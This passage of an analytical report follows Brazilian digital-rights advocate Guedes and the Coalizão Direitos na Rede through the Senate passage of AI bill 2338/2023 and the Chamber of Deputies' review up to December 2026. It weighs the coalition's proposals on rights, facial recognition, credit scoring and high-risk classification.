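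She cited the bill's treatment of indirect discrimination as an example of its attention to Brazil's own problems, above all structural racism. Because indirect discrimination covers unintended effects, a claimant would not have to show that a developer meant to discriminate. They would still need to show unequal results, which is difficult if the company keeps no data on race or won't share it. Claimants would therefore depend heavily on the bill's transparency duties.

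Guedes said that the latest draft, dated 28 November, still contained the necessary minimum. But she complained that the bill was losing substance with each version, mainly because of lobbying by big technology companies and industry. She did not name a deleted provision in her opening statement, but the next speaker, the labour prosecutor Renan Kalil, said that a series of workers' protections had shrunk to three items and that the right to human review of automated decisions affecting workers had gone. Data Privacy Brasil's *Nota pública sobre votação do projeto de lei de Inteligência Artificial* (2024), issued the same day, likewise supported the draft despite its setbacks for workers and warned about industry pressure.

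There is good evidence of the lobbying. Brasil de Fato, a left-wing news outlet, blamed the failure of an earlier committee vote on technology companies, the national industry confederation CNI and right-wing resistance. It is harder to show that lobbying caused any particular deletion. Some of the pressure had little to do with companies' costs. A Senado Federal report on amendments describes one proposal to delete the restriction on biometric identification and another to exempt public bodies from governance duties where those duties endangered public security.

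### The Senate vote

The committee approved the bill on 5 December after a deal between government and opposition. To get it through, Gomes removed some passages amid a dispute over the provisions on information integrity and disinformation, according to Brasil de Fato. The full Senate passed it on 10 December in a symbolic vote, which leaves no record of how each senator voted. Three senators, Hamilton Mourão, Cleitinho and Eduardo Girão, declared their opposition, according to Congresso em Foco's *Senado aprova regulamentação das IAs; texto segue para a Câmara*.

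Guedes told Brasil de Fato that the law was urgent because AI was already in use in Brazil. She mentioned digital artists who were losing work, and said that copyright mattered because AI uses human labour. She thought that the approved text guaranteed a minimum of safety and that the Chamber of Deputies would need to consider further amendments. In July she had said that the bill needed her two changes to stay consistent with its aim of protecting rights. By December she supported its passage without them, presumably because she thought a flawed law with enforceable duties was better than another period of self-regulation.

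The approved text also weakened preliminary assessment, which she had defended. It treats the assessment as good practice that can bring a company benefits, according to the wording quoted in Coalizão Direitos na Rede's *Classificação de Riscos* (2025). In that paper, the coalition was still asking for a ban on facial recognition in public security.

The Senate kept the ban on real-time biometric identification in public spaces, along with exceptions to it. Researchers at the federal public defender's office and CESeC, a centre for the study of public security, concluded that the text had so many exceptions that it worked as a broad authorisation, according to O Jacaré's *Estudo aponta riscos de tecnologias de reconhecimento facial* (2025). How the technology works supports their reading, because even a narrow exception can justify an identification network that runs all day.

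Credit scoring did not return to the high-risk list, though regulators could still add it later. The high-risk uses that Brasil de Fato named after the vote include autonomous vehicles, water and electricity supply, entrance exams and health care, but not lending.

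## Work during the Chamber of Deputies' review, 2025 to 2026

On 7 August 2025, the coalition wrote to the Chamber's special committee on AI, which was examining Bill 2338/2023. It named Guedes and Fernanda Rodrigues, the working group's two focal points, as its contacts for AI. Rodrigues was executive director of IRIS, an internet research institute in the coalition, by September 2026, according to Gazeta de Novo's *Especialistas defendem maior regulação de plataformas digitais* (2026). According to Deepenrich's copy of Guedes's profile, she became a focal point in August 2023, which would mean she already held the role when she addressed senators in 2024.

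Coalizão Direitos na Rede asked to meet committee members or their staff to discuss the bill's text and the Chamber's handling of it, and said the working group would be in Brasília from 18 to 21 August. The coalition had recently given deputies and their aides a training course on AI. The course was a sensible way to get a hearing, because aides often read a bill more closely than deputies do. It was also advocacy, since the coalition wanted particular changes to the bill.

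Two briefing papers, one on rights and one on risk, came with the letter. Both set the Senate's wording beside the wording the coalition wanted. The papers were prepared by the working group, which Guedes helped coordinate, and they show the group's positions. Neither lists an author, so it is unclear whether she drafted them.

### The list of rights

In the first paper, *Pílulas de Conhecimento sobre IA* ("knowledge pills on AI"), Coalizão Direitos na Rede calls the bill's section on rights non-negotiable. The coalition wants to keep articles 9 to 11 as they are, including the provision that lets people defend their rights in court, individually or collectively.

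The Senate text gives everyone affected by an AI system the right to know they are dealing with one, along with rights to privacy and non-discrimination. Only people affected by high-risk systems can also demand an explanation, contest a decision and have a human review it. Under the 2023 bill, the right to contest a decision depended on how seriously it affected the person. The change affects credit applicants because the Senate left credit scoring off the high-risk list. An applicant rejected by a model would have no right to an explanation under the bill, however serious the consequences, and would have to rely on the LGPD.

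As remedies, the coalition proposed adding human review and participation to the rights that apply to every system, and letting people use the high-risk rights against any system if they could show danger or actual harm.

The second seems better designed. A universal right to human review would cover spam filters and film recommendations, where the review could easily be a greater burden than the mistake. Tying the stronger rights to harm avoids this, but people may need the explanation to discover the harm. Unlike a rejected borrower, who at least knows about the refusal, a jobseeker may never learn that an algorithm withheld a job advertisement.

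Two other additions would let people learn what a system can and can't do, and require companies that use people's data to train or test AI to tell them clearly and let them refuse. The coalition derives the right to refuse from the LGPD and the consumer code. It is unclear from the wording whether a refusal would apply to models a company had already trained, where it would be hardest to honour.

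The coalition also wants to extend a duty to use clear, age-appropriate language from systems intended for vulnerable groups to any system that affects them. The duty would then cover, for example, a general benefits system that decides an elderly person's claim.

The coalition's main complaint about the rights that apply to high-risk systems is that one clause makes them depend on "the state of the art" of the technology. A company could release a system that nobody can explain and then argue that current methods don't allow an explanation. The coalition responds, following a note by Ação Educativa, that such a system isn't fit for use. This is a reasonable position for decisions about benefits or jobs. But the coalition put the same qualification into its own proposed right to human review, which makes its objection harder to defend.

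The coalition's wording was stricter on human oversight. The Senate text excuses a company from providing oversight of a high-risk system if it adopts effective alternatives and proves that oversight is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. The coalition's version would instead bar the company from putting that system on the market.

The coalition's rule is easy to defend when nobody can supervise a system, and harder to defend when supervision is possible but disproportionately expensive, because the alternatives may protect people just as well. For example, software that balances an electricity grid acts too fast for a person to approve each step, but engineers can still monitor it and shut it down. A regulator might well accept that as oversight. If it didn't, the rule would keep a useful system out of service.

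### Prohibited and high-risk uses

The Senate had made preliminary assessment optional. In the second paper, Coalizão Direitos na Rede wanted it compulsory again. It argued that this would not affect innovation in any way, because the bill exempts research and testing before a system reaches the market. That overstates the case, since a company would still have to pay for the assessment at launch, though the cost should be small for most systems.

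Regulators could simplify or waive the assessment for small companies, but a small company with a high-risk system would have the same duties as a large one. The coalition feared that small firms would otherwise develop risky systems under light rules and large groups would then buy them. But a company that skips the assessment under the waiver may not find out that its system is high-risk.

The coalition again asked for a complete ban on real-time facial recognition in public security. The Senate text keeps the 2023 bill's three kinds of exception, but now allows the technology in criminal investigations only when police have no other way to obtain the evidence. It adds exceptions for serious and imminent threats to life or physical safety, for recapturing fugitives, and for enforcing arrest warrants and other court-ordered restrictions.

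The coalition said that these exceptions would legalise much of what police already do. It also said that they leave the regulation of the permitted uses unclear, because the bill does not give them a risk level or specify which governance duties apply. The second complaint is partly right. The Senate text requires these uses to be proportionate and strictly necessary, and an official must review the algorithm's inference, but it does not make clear whether police must carry out an impact assessment.

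The coalition's replacement wording may have an unintended effect. The Senate's ban covers real-time remote identification in any space open to the public, whoever uses it, apart from the exceptions. The coalition's version bans it "for purposes of public security". Read literally, this would stop the police but allow a shopping centre to identify its customers for marketing, which the Senate text prohibits. The coalition could fix this by deleting only the exceptions from the Senate's wording.

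Several bans in the Senate text apply only to systems built "with the purpose of" causing a listed harm. The coalition wanted to remove those words because intent is hard to prove. The coalition's best example is software that can generate sexual abuse material involving children, which the Senate text would allow if the developer had built it for something else. But the proposed alternative, a ban on systems that "enable" such material, could cover almost any general image generator that a determined user can misuse. A duty to build in effective safeguards would address the problem better. Legislators could strengthen the Senate text's existing general duty to take measures against prohibited uses.

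The coalition would also move two uses from the high-risk list to the prohibited list. One is profiling people to predict crimes. The Senate text contradicts itself on this use, because article 13 bans systems meant to assess a person's risk of offending from their traits or past behaviour, while article 14 lists similar profiling by administrative authorities as high-risk, which makes it lawful.

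As evidence, the coalition cites an investigation by the American news organisation ProPublica into COMPAS, a program that estimates whether defendants will reoffend. ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated Black defendants high-risk about twice as often as white ones. The developer replied that a given score indicated about the same likelihood of reoffending in both groups. Researchers later showed that both could be right, because an imperfect score generally can't satisfy both standards of fairness when the groups' recorded reoffending rates differ. This makes it less likely that better engineering will remove the problem, though it doesn't prove that a ban is the only answer.

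The coalition also wants to ban emotion recognition in public and "semi-open" places, except for supervised therapeutic use with consent. It says research has shown that nobody can reliably read emotions from a face, and compares the technology to the work of Cesare Lombroso, the nineteenth-century criminologist who thought he could recognise criminals by their features. The EU's AI Act instead bans emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, where people find it hardest to refuse. The coalition's ban might not cover a video job interview, unless a regulator treated it as "automated behavioural assessment", which the wording also mentions.

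The coalition wanted to put credit scoring back on the high-risk list, along with large-scale content recommendation that aims to maximise the time people spend on a service. It insisted that listing content recommendation would not be platform regulation, because the duties would apply to the AI system. The distinction would make little practical difference for a social network, whose feed is its main product. The request on content recommendation was probably the hardest to win, given the Senate's fight over information integrity.

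Most of the process for updating the high-risk list would stay. An attempt to stop regulators from adding uses to the list had failed in the Senate, according to Brasil de Fato. The coalition pointed out that any update requires public participation and a regulatory impact analysis, that regulators can set transition periods, and that the affected industries can comment. This answers investors' fear of sudden reclassification better than Guedes did in July 2024, when she said only that the list could change.

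### What changed from her Senate testimony

Guedes's July 2024 demands on facial recognition and credit scoring both reappear in the second paper, where the coalition also repeats one of her reasons for the credit scoring demand. In July 2024 she was also defending the draft's preliminary assessment duty against critics. A year later, the coalition was trying to get that duty restored.

The requests on emotion recognition, crime prediction, training data and human oversight go beyond her two demands. Some respond to wording the Senate adopted after July, so they don't necessarily mean the group had become more ambitious.

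Neither paper includes a requirement that impact assessments involve the people a system will affect, although the lack of one was Guedes and her co-authors' strongest criticism of the bill in 2023. In December 2024, according to the transcript from Senado Federal, she told the human rights committee that these people should have a say, including on whether they need the technology at all. The papers also leave out work, copyright and the environment. They were the first two in a series, each on a single subject, so the coalition may have been saving these for later papers.

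The working group was still interested in labour and the environment. In January 2025, six of its member organisations included both in a list of priorities for the international AI summit in Paris (ARTIGO 19, *AI Action Summit (2025)*, 2025). They asked for protection against dismissals and worsening working conditions, and drew attention to the poorly paid contractors who prepare data for AI systems. They also wanted rules to limit the concentration of ownership among the largest AI companies, a subject the two briefing papers barely discuss.

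The tone changed as well. In July 2024 Guedes had said that people who still set regulation against innovation wanted to go on violating rights. The briefing papers were meant to win over deputies, so it makes sense that they don't question opponents' motives and that they propose some relief for small companies.

### Consultancies and other work

According to her profile, Guedes began consulting in May 2024 for Consumers International, a global federation of consumer organisations, and in August 2024 for the Brazil and South America office of ARTIGO 19, which campaigns for freedom of expression. The profile also lists her as a member of the Rio de Janeiro bar's data protection and privacy commission from January 2024. It is the only evidence for these roles, and it does not describe her duties in either consultancy or establish how long they lasted.

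ARTIGO 19 presented the summit priorities on 29 January 2025 at an event it organised with the French embassy and Brazil's foreign ministry. According to her profile, Guedes was then both a consultant to ARTIGO 19 and a focal point of the working group. She may well have contributed to the document, but it credits only organisations.

Little information is available about her own work after August 2025, and there is no sign that she changed jobs. She may have continued working on the bill, since much of the coalition's work appears under its collective name.

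### The bill in December 2026

The Chamber had apparently still not voted on Bill 2338/2023 by early December 2026, two years after the Senate passed it. Aguinaldo Ribeiro, of the centre-right party PP, is the bill's rapporteur and writes the version that deputies will vote on. Lins (2026) reported in *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado* that on 9 June 2026 the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, ruled out a vote that week because Ribeiro had not finished his report. Motta also wanted to talk to the Senate first. Ribeiro was still rapporteur in late August, during the election campaign, according to PB Agora's *Aguinaldo defende protagonismo do Brasil na nova economia digital* (2026).

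A companion bill from the federal government would create the national system of AI regulators, according to Jornal Empresas e Negócios (2026). The government presumably sent it because, under the constitution, only the president can introduce most bills that give federal agencies new tasks. Without it, companies might challenge the oversight system in court.

The coalition has reason to worry about Ribeiro's report. According to *Deputado que relatou incentivos bilionários atua para enfraquecer PL das Big Techs* (Prado, 2026), he favours looser duties for AI companies. He also handled a bill giving tax breaks to data centres and visited Google, Meta and Microsoft on a publicly funded trip. The article is hostile to him and relies partly on his opponents. Neither the trip nor the tax bill shows how he will treat facial recognition or credit scoring.

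Vilanova (2026) reported on 3 December 2026, in *Câmara aprova PL que permite regulação das big techs no Brasil*, that the Chamber had passed a bill to regulate large technology companies. This separate bill concerns competition in digital markets and now goes to the Senate.

If the Chamber amends the AI bill, the bill must return to the Senate, which can accept the changes or restore its own wording. This limits how far Ribeiro can weaken the text, but the coalition would also have to win support for its changes in both houses. The deputies who received the August 2025 letter have little time left, because a newly elected Chamber takes office in February 2027. The bill would carry over into the new term because it came from the Senate, but the Chamber's special committees would be dissolved.
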